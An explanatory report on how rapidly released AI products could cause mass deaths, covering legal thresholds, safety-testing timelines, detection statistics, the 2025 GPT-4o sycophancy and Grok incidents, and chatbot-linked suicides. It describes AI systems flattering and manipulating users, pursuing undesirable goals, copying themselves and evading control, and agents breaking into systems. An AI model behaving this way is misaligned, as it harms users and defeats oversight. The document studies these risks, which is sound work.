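# How rapidly released AI products could cause large-scale loss of life

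## What does the claim say, and how many deaths would count?

Some AI safety researchers argue that AI products that do mental work could contribute to very large numbers of deaths if they spread faster than people can test and adapt to them. In some versions of the argument, people die because a chatbot gave them bad advice or because they lost their jobs. In others, the software behind a hospital or power grid fails, an attacker gets expert help from AI, or an automated economy gradually stops supplying what people need to live. Critics mainly reply that such harms would build up slowly enough for people to notice and stop them.

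The software at issue has no settled name. Here, "cognitive AI product" means software, sold or given away, that does mental work for its users. Examples include a chatbot that a parent asks about a feverish child's symptoms and a coding tool that a hospital programmer uses to write the script that reorders blood supplies. A wholesaler could also use an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions, to read invoices, pay suppliers and restock the warehouse.

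### Development, release and diffusion

A trained model may have no users outside the company that developed it. Release is the decision to let outsiders have it. The legal word is "deploy", and the text of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define it identically. A developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, alter or copy the model or build it into other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Both laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Putting such a model in a free app is therefore deployment, but lending it to a few outside testers is not.

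Diffusion comes after release, as people and organisations adopt the technology and rearrange their work around it. A company can release a health app in an afternoon, but years may pass before patients rely on it so much that a clinic closes its night-time phone line. Only then would a failure of the app leave somebody without help.

Rapid release means making a product available to very many people before anyone has tested its effects at that scale or could absorb them. In a staged release, a small group gets the product first and the company widens access as evidence comes in. The choice matters because the same model can do different amounts of harm depending on who can reach it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, who set out to translate AI companies' differing danger thresholds into common terms, write this for deliberate misuse as

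E[H_r] = s_r × E[H]

Here E[H] is the yearly harm the researchers expect from a model that anyone can reach through a public programming interface, and s_r is a multiplier for release condition r. Public access has a multiplier of 1, and restricted access has a lower one. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its developer cannot withdraw it. Its multiplier can exceed 1 because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety training. The researchers say that the multipliers are illustrative guesses and that this part of their model of harm has the weakest evidence. Still, the formula separates how capable a model is from how widely its developer releases it, which public argument tends to conflate.

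### The argument in four premises

1. Companies release capable AI products quickly, to very many people.
2. Some of these products carry a serious hazard that nobody has detected, or remove a barrier that used to prevent harm.
3. The hazard reaches something on which many lives depend.
4. Correction comes too late to prevent most of the deaths.

If all four premises hold for a product, many people die who would otherwise have lived, but if any premise fails, few or none do. A chatbot that gives lethal advice to three people satisfies the second premise but not the third. A faulty update that disables a hospital's records system also satisfies the third, but not the fourth if staff switch to paper within the hour.

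The second premise covers two different situations. A product may have a defect, such as a dosage error that appears only in a rare combination of drugs. Or it may work exactly as its makers intended and give a would-be poisoner a skill whose absence had protected other people. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that, besides lacking data, analysts of advanced AI cannot list the disasters to which they would assign probabilities, and tend to infer future risks from past experience alone. They propose generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically, then having people estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do, as an insurance underwriter would. Their argument supports the claim that some hazards are unknown, but it doesn't show that any particular product has one.

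The third premise can be true in two ways. The product may be part of an essential system, such as a water supply or emergency dispatch, or it may have so many users that a tiny risk to each adds up to many deaths.

The fourth turns on the response lag, the time between a harm becoming detectable and effective action against it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a compact way to think about this. They define a gap

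G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

between what AI systems can do at time t and the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. If the first term grows faster than the second, the gap widens. But neither quantity has an agreed measure, as they readily admit, and a widening gap does not by itself make control inadequate, because safeguards may have started with plenty of margin. So the familiar complaint that AI moves faster than regulators falls short of the fourth premise. Somebody who wants to establish it has to take a particular harm and show that the deaths arrive before the fix.

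Each pathway needs its own support for all four premises. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly require arguments about human extinction to give separate evidence for every step from the first failure to the final outcome, since evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. If each premise has an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the probability that all four hold is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6 per cent. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages of a cyberattack in this way and call the structure an AND-gate, since every stage must succeed.

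Adding pathways, by contrast, raises the overall probability, because only one has to lead to large-scale loss of life. With five independent pathways at 6.25 per cent each, the chance that at least one completes is 1 − (1 − 0.0625)⁵, or roughly 28 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the pathways are surely not independent. A government that is too slow to stop one harm will probably be slow with the next, so the failures would tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one would be lower than 28 per cent. Still, the calculation may help explain why the claim looks less far-fetched to someone who considers the whole list than to someone who examines one pathway.

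### The 2024 consensus paper

The phrase "large-scale loss of life" appears in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short paper published in *Science* on 20 May 2024. Its 25 authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The paper describes a sequence that begins with commercial competition. Companies race to build general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work and increasingly act on their own. Some of these systems come to pursue undesirable goals. This may happen because a malicious person builds the goals in, the reward signal used in training captures the developers' intentions poorly, or the system meets situations that its training data didn't cover.

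Such a system could then win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself across servers. It could exploit weaknesses in the software behind banking, supply chains, armed forces and governments. Bengio and colleagues add a second route, in which AI systems gain influence without scheming because people give it to them. Once AI systems are faster and cheaper than workers, an organisation that keeps paying people to check every AI decision may lose out to rivals that have stopped. Either way, human intervention eventually stops working, cybercrime and manipulation escalate, and the process could end in "a large-scale loss of life and the biosphere" and the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

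The paper supports some of the four premises better than others. The handover route explains reasonably well why companies would release quickly and check little. Bengio and colleagues support the premise about hidden hazards by pointing out that developers often discover a model's capabilities only after deployment, and that tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. For late correction, they offer an analogy with climate change, which took decades to acknowledge and confront, and they warn that decades could be too long for AI. They give the third premise the least attention. They name the systems an AI might disrupt without tracing how the disruption kills people, and they move from lost control to mass death in about two sentences. They don't estimate the number of deaths or the probability, and they make the outcome conditional on a lack of sufficient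 caution.

They were also writing mostly about future systems, since the AI of early 2024 had, in their words, "limited autonomy". That description soon became outdated. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, AI agents built by Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI went rogue in 2026 and broke into hundreds of systems at firms and public bodies in the United States and Australia. The article still describes the first big AI-enabled tragedy as yet to come.

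### Fifty people, a million people, or everyone

Bengio and colleagues don't define "large-scale", and the figures others give differ by a factor of thousands. The low figure comes from a paper that Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. The paper is a "pre-mortem", in which researchers imagine a failure in advance, here a major terrorist attack with AI assistance, and work out how it came about. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote it, told the Harvard Gazette that the group borrowed its threshold from laws on frontier AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a much higher figure. It reports a Delphi study, which surveyed the same 272 experts over several rounds.

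| Who uses the threshold | People | Money | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York law | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident of certain kinds |
| Belfer Center | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage | A terrorism incident |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion in financial loss | A catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 |
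| Sienicki and Sienicki, on extinction | Everyone | None | The death of every living human |

A million deaths is 20,000 times the legal threshold, and the world's population is about 8,000 times a million. Evidence that a product could cross one of these thresholds is only weak evidence that it could cross the next. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, since people live dispersed across the planet in very different circumstances. They also describe permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over its own future while people stay alive and even prosperous. That would be bad, but it would not count as loss of life.

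When experts in the study give a probability of catastrophe, they don't necessarily mean mass death, because an outcome can count as catastrophic if it costs $100 billion, even if nobody dies. For comparison, Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, though that figure includes what organisations spend on defence.

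The wording of the two laws deserves a closer look, because it leaves out most of the claim. Both define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm, so the model need not be its sole cause. Fifty-one serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

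- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators almost certainly meant "arising from a single incident" to apply to the deaths as well as the property damage. The grammar also allows it to apply to the damage alone, but then the list of conduct would not apply to the deaths either. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, quotes the same definition from the final New York Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The number was negotiated. An earlier draft of the California bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and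 a later Assembly analysis gives it as 50.

This definition fits deliberate attacks and runaway agents well, but it excludes mass unemployment and bad medical advice spread over millions of conversations. Both laws also exclude information that a person could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. A hospital system that fails under ordinary human supervision would probably fall outside them too. The single-incident test leaves out what some writers call accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it cannot absorb a further shock. They distinguish this from decisive risk, which comes from one overwhelming event. These exclusions are not flaws in the statutes, whose main purpose is to make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents (within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York). But fifty is a poor guide to what "large-scale" means, since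 one airliner crash can kill three times as many. The claim becomes interesting somewhere in the thousands of deaths, and it can be true at a million without any prospect of human extinction.

### Excess deaths

When harm doesn't come from a single incident, the usual measure is excess deaths, the number of people who died minus the number who would have died without the event. Nobody can observe the second number, so statisticians estimate it from deaths in earlier years, adjusting for changes such as an ageing population. Anterola and colleagues use the same subtraction in their model of misuse, defining the harm attributable to AI as the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it.

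In a hypothetical country of 300 million people, three million die in a normal year. A hundred million people there use a product that raises each user's risk of dying that year by one in ten thousand. The product kills ten thousand people a year, two hundred times the legal threshold, but raises total deaths by only a third of one per cent. A bad influenza season can raise the total by more. The death certificates would give ordinary causes, such as heart attack, overdose or suicide, and each family would know of only one death. By contrast, when a building collapses and kills sixty people, the country knows by evening, and investigators have a site, a time and a list of victims.

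Comparing users with non-users would help somewhat. About a million of the hundred million users would have died that year anyway, so the product raises their death rate by one per cent. To find an effect of that size, researchers would need to know who used the product and for what, and the company may be the only one with those records. They would also have to adjust for existing illness, since people who ask a chatbot about chest pain are more likely to have heart disease already.

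Excess deaths are also a net figure. If a product kills ten thousand people but saves twelve thousand others by sending them to a doctor in time, total deaths fall by two thousand, and the excess-death figure does not show the ten thousand deaths it caused.

This matters for the fourth premise because the response lag starts only when a harm becomes detectable. The building collapse is detectable immediately, but the harm in the invented country could go undetected for years, with ten thousand people dying each year before anyone had a reason to act.

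## Why would it matter how fast AI products are released?

Releasing an AI product sooner leaves less time to find dangerous faults. Delay alone doesn't make a product that kills one user in a million any safer, but testers might use the extra months to find the fault, or the company might try the product on a small group and notice something odd. Competition discourages any one company from waiting, and a product becomes harder to withdraw once people depend on it.

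### Less time to test

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with more time can write tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break and run them again. With less time, they are more likely to miss a dangerous capability. Yet companies typically give outside evaluators days rather than weeks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer testing takes staff time and can disrupt a release schedule.

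In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that safety testing took six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

Figures for individual models are less complete. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times that companies and outside evaluators had disclosed. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen only spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, SecureBio works on biological threats, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body.

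| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
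| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The time outside testers get before a release fell sharply between 2023 and September 2024, and has gone up and down since. For GPT-4, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which miclchen quotes, suggests at least 20 business days of testing for most serious risks. GPT-5 comes closest to that, since METR got its first version four weeks before release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that one developer, which had at least nine outside testers, gave none of them more than two to three weeks of continuous access.

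Evaluators who get only short access to a model sometimes give no assessment of it. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, didn't formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take too long. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 at all before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

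A few more weeks of testing helps most with capabilities that testers know to look for and behaviour that turns up often, but does little to reveal rare faults. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. Testers who read 10,000 conversations have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, and tripling their time raises that to about 3 per cent. If 500 million people then have one conversation each, about 500 of them get the dangerous answer.

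Testing also protects people only if a bad result can stop the release. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, describes one framework that used to rule out releasing a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe. The later version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. That isn't obviously a weaker rule, but it depends on somebody having time to check that the safeguards work. Developers also change which risks their frameworks cover. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025).

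### GPT-4o, April 2025

Later that month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with its users far too much, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked like an improvement on its own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward signal in training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

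OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. They seemed to like the new version, which was to be expected because it flattered them. Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update anyway and later described this as the wrong call. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification for its models has a section against sycophancy.

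So a longer test would not necessarily have helped, because more weeks of the same A/B test would presumably have produced more approval. OpenAI had no measure of the fault and was unwilling to delay the launch over a few people's unease. It has since said that it will block launches over such problems even when the numbers look good.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The update reached at most that many people, since some of them would not have opened the app on those days.

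### Grok, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an xAI update changed how Grok handled those posts. The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and sexually assaulting him, as Jewish Insider reported.

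xAI told members of Congress that the underlying model had not changed. An unintended update to the code around the model had switched on old instructions, which told the bot to copy the tone of the user and not to worry about causing offence. Testers could have spent months on the model itself without finding this. The company said that it carried out extensive evaluations before any update, and that it had now added further pre-release tests.

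Similar failures had happened before, though. In May 2025 Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial after what xAI called an unauthorised change to its instructions, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to praise Hitler in less than a day. Testing the updated bot with a few hostile prompts might well have exposed the problem.

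xAI said the faulty update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. But Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* puts the bot's last public reply at 5:43 pm on 8 July, which makes the duration nearly 19 hours. It is unclear how many people saw the posts. X had about 520 million users that December, according to Social Media Today, so the posts probably reached some fraction of them, plus anyone who saw screenshots elsewhere.

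Neither company mentioned a death in its account. Both companies fixed the problem quickly because it was easy to see. Anyone could read the posts, and ChatGPT's users could tell that it had started to gush. A small rise in deaths would be much harder to notice.

### An illustration: one extra death per million users

Suppose a product causes one extra death per million users each month, from a cause that already kills 11.7 per million each month, or 14 per 100,000 a year. That is a plausible background rate for a single cause such as suicide. All these numbers are invented for illustration.

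Deaths vary from month to month by chance. If a group expects B deaths, the typical variation (one standard deviation) is about √B. Suppose statisticians raise the alarm when the extra deaths reach three standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 740 checks. With N million users, a background rate b, an extra rate e and t months of use, the alarm comes when

N × e × t = 3 × √(N × b × t)

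Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the number of extra deaths by that point:

N × e × t = 9 × b / e = 9 × 11.7 / 1 ≈ 105

The number of users, N, cancels out, so about 105 people die before the alarm whether the product has ten million users or a billion. A larger group produces evidence faster, but it also produces deaths faster in exactly the same proportion. The number of users affects the death toll only afterwards, during the response lag, while the company investigates, argues with regulators and prepares a fix. In the table, this lag is six months.

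| | 10 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths per month | 10 | 1,000 |
| Time until the alarm | About 10½ months | About 3 days |
| Extra deaths before the alarm | 105 | 105 |
| Extra deaths during the lag | 60 | 6,000 |
| Total | 165 | 6,105 |

On these assumptions, rapid release causes deaths mainly through the lag between the alarm and the company's reaction. If the company could react within two days, roughly as fast as OpenAI did once the GPT-4o problem was clear, about 67 more of the billion users would die instead of 6,000.

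The calculation generously assumes that statisticians know the background rate, that somebody links every death to the dead person's use of the product, and that the hazard stays constant. Linked records matter because if investigators knew only that users had died, and not the cause, the background would be all deaths, perhaps 833 per million a month. The alarm would then require 9 × 833 / 1, or about 7,500, extra deaths, which would take seven and a half months even with a billion users.

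Knowing the background rate may be harder still. The extra risk here is about 8.5 per cent of the background. If statisticians' estimate of the background has a standard error above about 3 per cent, the excess can never reach three standard deviations, however many users there are, because adding users doesn't correct for differences between the groups being compared. The background rate among people who confide in a chatbot could easily differ from other people's by more than that. The "three days" in the table is therefore best read as a lower limit that nobody would reach in practice. Statisticians might never detect a weak hazard spread over many users.

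A stronger hazard is easier to detect. If it causes ten extra deaths per million a month, the same formula gives an alarm after 10 or 11 deaths, but each month of lag then results in ten times as many deaths.

### Why a careful company might not wait

Competition might keep even a responsible company from delaying a product when waiting could save lives for a modest sacrifice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an "AI race" in which competition drives companies and governments to deploy unsafe AI systems even though this is in nobody's interest.

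A small game, again with invented numbers, shows how that can happen. Two firms share a market worth 10, and each can test for another month or release now. If they make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one releases now, it gets 7 and its rival gets 3. Each firm loses 1.5 for every hasty release, by either firm, through lost trust and new regulation, since the public tends to blame the whole industry. The first firm's results are as follows:

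| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 5 | 1.5 |
| Firm releases now | 5.5 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by releasing now. The rival has the same payoffs, so both release and each gets 2, although each would get 5 if both waited. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless, and the table doesn't include users' deaths.

The result depends on who pays for the damage. If a hasty firm had to bear the whole cost of 3, releasing alone would earn it 7 − 3 = 4, less than the 5 it gets when both test, and testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A rule that made both firms wait would also work. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. In discussing misuse, they also warn that when many groups hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious can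 decide the outcome for everyone.

The lead in the real market does change hands quickly. GPT-4 led for about a year on an index of language model capabilities that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. From February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Twenty business days of outside testing would take more than half of that time. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, o1 followed o1-mini after 96 days, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 104 days later, and o3 followed 16 days after that.

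Individual companies also release new versions often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two months after Opus 4.5, and that the improvement seemed too large for such a small change in version number.

If no company stays ahead for more than a few weeks, a firm that releases a month late loses nothing permanent unless its customers leave for good. Short leads therefore don't prove that waiting harms a company. Epoch AI thinks the small gap puts companies under pressure to keep improving their models, but says they can also compete on other services, such as better integration with customers' software. City AM links OpenAI's shorter tests to its race with Google, Meta and xAI. This is a journalist's explanation of one company's behaviour, and it is hard to know whether OpenAI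 would have shortened its tests without rivals.

A company can put out a bad release without suffering much for it. The day after Grok's outburst, Musk announced a new version and said it would reach Tesla cars within the week. According to a press release from Senator John Hickenlooper's office, xAI launched that version, Grok 4, without documenting any safety testing. Within days, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. One case can't establish a general rule, but this is the sort of outcome we would expect if the race argument is right.

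### Products that people cannot do without

In the illustration, the company eventually withdraws the product and the deaths stop. But when people depend on a product, withdrawing it can also cause deaths. Once clinics have closed their night-time phone lines and let the nurses go, switching off a faulty health app leaves patients with nobody to call. If 1,000 people a month die because of the product, and 2,000 a month would die without it until the clinics had rehired their staff, then it is right to leave it running until they have rehired, so the lag grows even though everyone is behaving sensibly.

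Fast release contributes to large-scale loss of life when people adopt a product before there is enough evidence that it is safe. If the fault had been found when only ten clinics were using the product, they could have gone back to relying on their nurses the same week.

Hendrycks and colleagues list dependence on AI systems among the possible results of corporate competition. The two failures of 2025 provide only slight evidence of it. OpenAI took about 24 hours to complete its rollback because it wanted to keep ChatGPT stable, and it later noted how many people now relied on a single system for guidance. But it could still restore the previous week's model. X stopped Grok from replying, and nobody's safety depended on Grok's replies. Testing the dependence argument would require a product whose users no longer had an earlier version, or a person, to fall back on.

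### The case against holding products back

Plenty of people think that slower release would do more harm than good, and some of their reasons are strong.

One argument for fast release is that real use finds faults that tests miss. OpenAI drew this lesson from the GPT-4o episode, accepting that its tests could not catch everything and arguing that public use helps it notice subtle problems. In a week, 500 million users will run into faults that a team of testers might not meet in years. But users found GPT-4o's sycophancy within about three days, and it seems unlikely that all 500 million were needed. A few million might have been enough if the company had been watching for the right thing.

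Holding products back could also make each later release a bigger jump in capability. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a company that releases every seven weeks gives its users an increase of about 2 points each time, and one that releases once a year gives them 14. Smaller steps give doctors, teachers and regulators a chance to learn each product's faults before a more capable one arrives. A company that withholds its models can also keep developing them, and may end up with systems far more capable than any the public has used. Both arguments depend on people using the time between small steps to adapt. They also depend on the index being a guide to danger, though it measures performance on tests.

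Delay leads to deaths if the product would have saved lives. In the same illustration, suppose the company doesn't know whether its product causes one death per million users a month or prevents one. It could release to a billion people at once, or start with ten million and wait ten and a half months for a clear answer. If the product is harmful, the slow start saves 5,940 lives. If it is beneficial, the other 990 million people go without it during the wait, and about 10,400 of them die who would have lived. On these numbers, the slow start is worthwhile only if the product is more than about 64 per cent likely to be harmful, and hardly anyone would release a product with those odds.

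That is a serious objection to very cautious release, but it depends heavily on the size of the first group. If the first group is 100 million people instead, getting the answer takes about a month. A harmful product then kills 5,400 fewer people than it would have among a billion, while delaying a beneficial one leads to about 950 deaths it would have prevented. The staged release therefore saves lives on average if the chance of harm is above roughly 15 per cent. That threshold would be lower still if the lag were longer than six months, or if the possible harm were larger than the possible benefit. The calculation still assumes, generously, that statisticians can detect the effect at all.

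None of this works for an open-weight model, because a company cannot take one back after releasing it to 100 million people. Delaying its release may not achieve much either. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, so a company that withholds a capability may keep it from the public for only about that long.

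## Could harmful advice kill many people?

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is accountable. Its decision tree has six outcomes. In the first, no single group built the harmful technology. In the second and third, one group did, and the product had either a bigger effect than its makers expected or a worse one. In the fourth, the makers foresee the harm but carry on because the product earns money. In the fifth, criminals use AI as a weapon, and in the sixth, governments do.

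The effects of a chatbot's advice can be bigger or worse than expected, even if everyone at the company that makes it means well. Critch and Russell illustrate each case with a fictional story. Nobody dies in either story, but both describe ways advice can do harm that checking single answers would miss.

### The advice bot and the email helper

In one story, a chatbot helps people talk about stress. Users in a six-month trial say it helps them a lot, so its makers release a free offline version. Soon more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often tells them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. Someone who got this advice alone might think about quitting their job and then forget the idea. But their friends get the same advice and think about quitting too, so quitting starts to seem normal. Whole groups of friends leave their jobs or drop out of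 college, and unemployment rises.

The trial didn't detect this because it didn't include whole groups of friends, and running it for longer with the same people wouldn't have helped. This complicates the case for staged release, because a company that tries its product on ten million people scattered around the world may learn less about this kind of harm than one that gives it to everybody at a single university.

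The other story is about an email helper that suggests replies and privately tells the user why each is a good idea. When Julia invites the user to a party, the helper advises against mentioning an earlier appointment with Kevin, because Julia might be jealous. The helper learns only from whether the user sends the suggested message. Nervous users send it more often because they feel the helper is getting them through a tricky situation, so the helper learns to make people nervous. Years pass before everyone notices the pattern, and by then many people have become excessively distrustful of others.

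A rough calculation shows how small the initial preference can be. Suppose users send 50 per cent of suggestions that come with a neutral explanation and 55 per cent of those with a slightly alarming one. Suppose also that each round of training makes a style more common in proportion to how often users accept it. If p is the share of alarming explanations now, the share after the next round is

p′ = 0.55p / (0.55p + 0.50(1 − p))

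Each round of training multiplies the odds of an alarming explanation by 1.1. If 1 per cent of explanations are alarming at the start, about 54 per cent will be alarming after 50 rounds. The numbers are invented and real training is more complicated, but GPT-4o probably became more flattering in a similar way, through training on users' thumbs-up ratings.

Critch and Russell suggest that the company should have asked users how they were feeling about their email, to measure benefit separately from use. Such a survey might well reveal anxiety, but it would be much worse at revealing a fault that kills people, because users who had died could not respond.

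### Scope sensitivity

If a bot persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, that person has a relaxing walk, but if a million copies each persuade someone, the park is horribly crowded. Critch and Russell conclude that the right behaviour for an AI system depends on how many copies are running, and that it should usually be more cautious when there are more. They call this scope sensitivity.

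The same effect could kill people in an emergency. Suppose a wildfire will reach a town in three hours, and the best road out carries 1,000 cars an hour. If a chatbot recommends that road to 2,000 households with a car each, they all escape, but if it recommends the road to 10,000 such households, 7,000 cars are still queuing when the fire arrives. Each answer would have been good advice if few other people had received it, so a tester who checked the answers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

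To avoid this, each copy of the system would need a rough count of the others. Critch and Russell think this requires some communication between copies, perhaps through human overseers who limit the size of a trial. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers could arrange this communication fairly easily, but a copy on a laptop with no internet connection could not take part.

The deaths that families have actually blamed on chatbots happened for simpler reasons, mostly one at a time.

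### Deaths among users and deaths caused by chatbots

*The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* (Goedecke, June 2025) noted that sites such as Character.AI and Chai had been linked to users' suicides. These sites let users give a chatbot almost any personality, and Goedecke thought some of the bots would inevitably encourage self-harm. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024, sued Character.AI that October, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026.

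The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to their complaint, the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times. Both figures could be right, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still do harm in the rest of the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, a problem that short tests would tend to miss.

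Four of the seven lawsuits that families and users filed against OpenAI in November 2025 concerned suicides. At most a few dozen deaths had reached the courts or the press by the end of that year. The true number could be much higher if most families never read the conversations, or lower if some of these people would have died anyway.

A more useful figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. But ChatGPT did not necessarily make these people suicidal, and most of them presumably survived.

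The World Health Organization counts about 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, about 70,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year, or 1,400 a week, even if the product had no effect. Many of them would leave behind conversations that looked terrible to their families.

If ChatGPT changed its users' suicide rate by 1 per cent, about 700 more or fewer people would die each year. It would have to raise the rate by about 14 per cent to cause 10,000 extra deaths a year. That seems like a large effect for a product that most people use for homework and emails, though it is not absurd if the effect is concentrated among the 1.2 million. Statisticians would find it very hard to detect a 1 per cent change in either direction, for the reasons given in the example of one extra death per million users.

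OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An update to GPT-5 raised the share of answers that met the company's standards from 77 to 91 per cent. This is a big improvement, but OpenAI set the standards itself and graded the answers with its own automated system, and nobody knows how many lives the difference saves.

### Medical and crisis advice

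OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If one in a million of each day's users died because of the answer, that would be about 14,600 deaths a year. If another one in a million survived because of the answer, for instance by going to hospital in time, the two effects would cancel out. Experiments so far have been much too small to measure either effect, but they show where the advice fails.

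In a *Nature Medicine* study, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what sort of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could consult a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in less than 35 per cent and chose the right level of care in less than 45 per cent, both no better than the control group.

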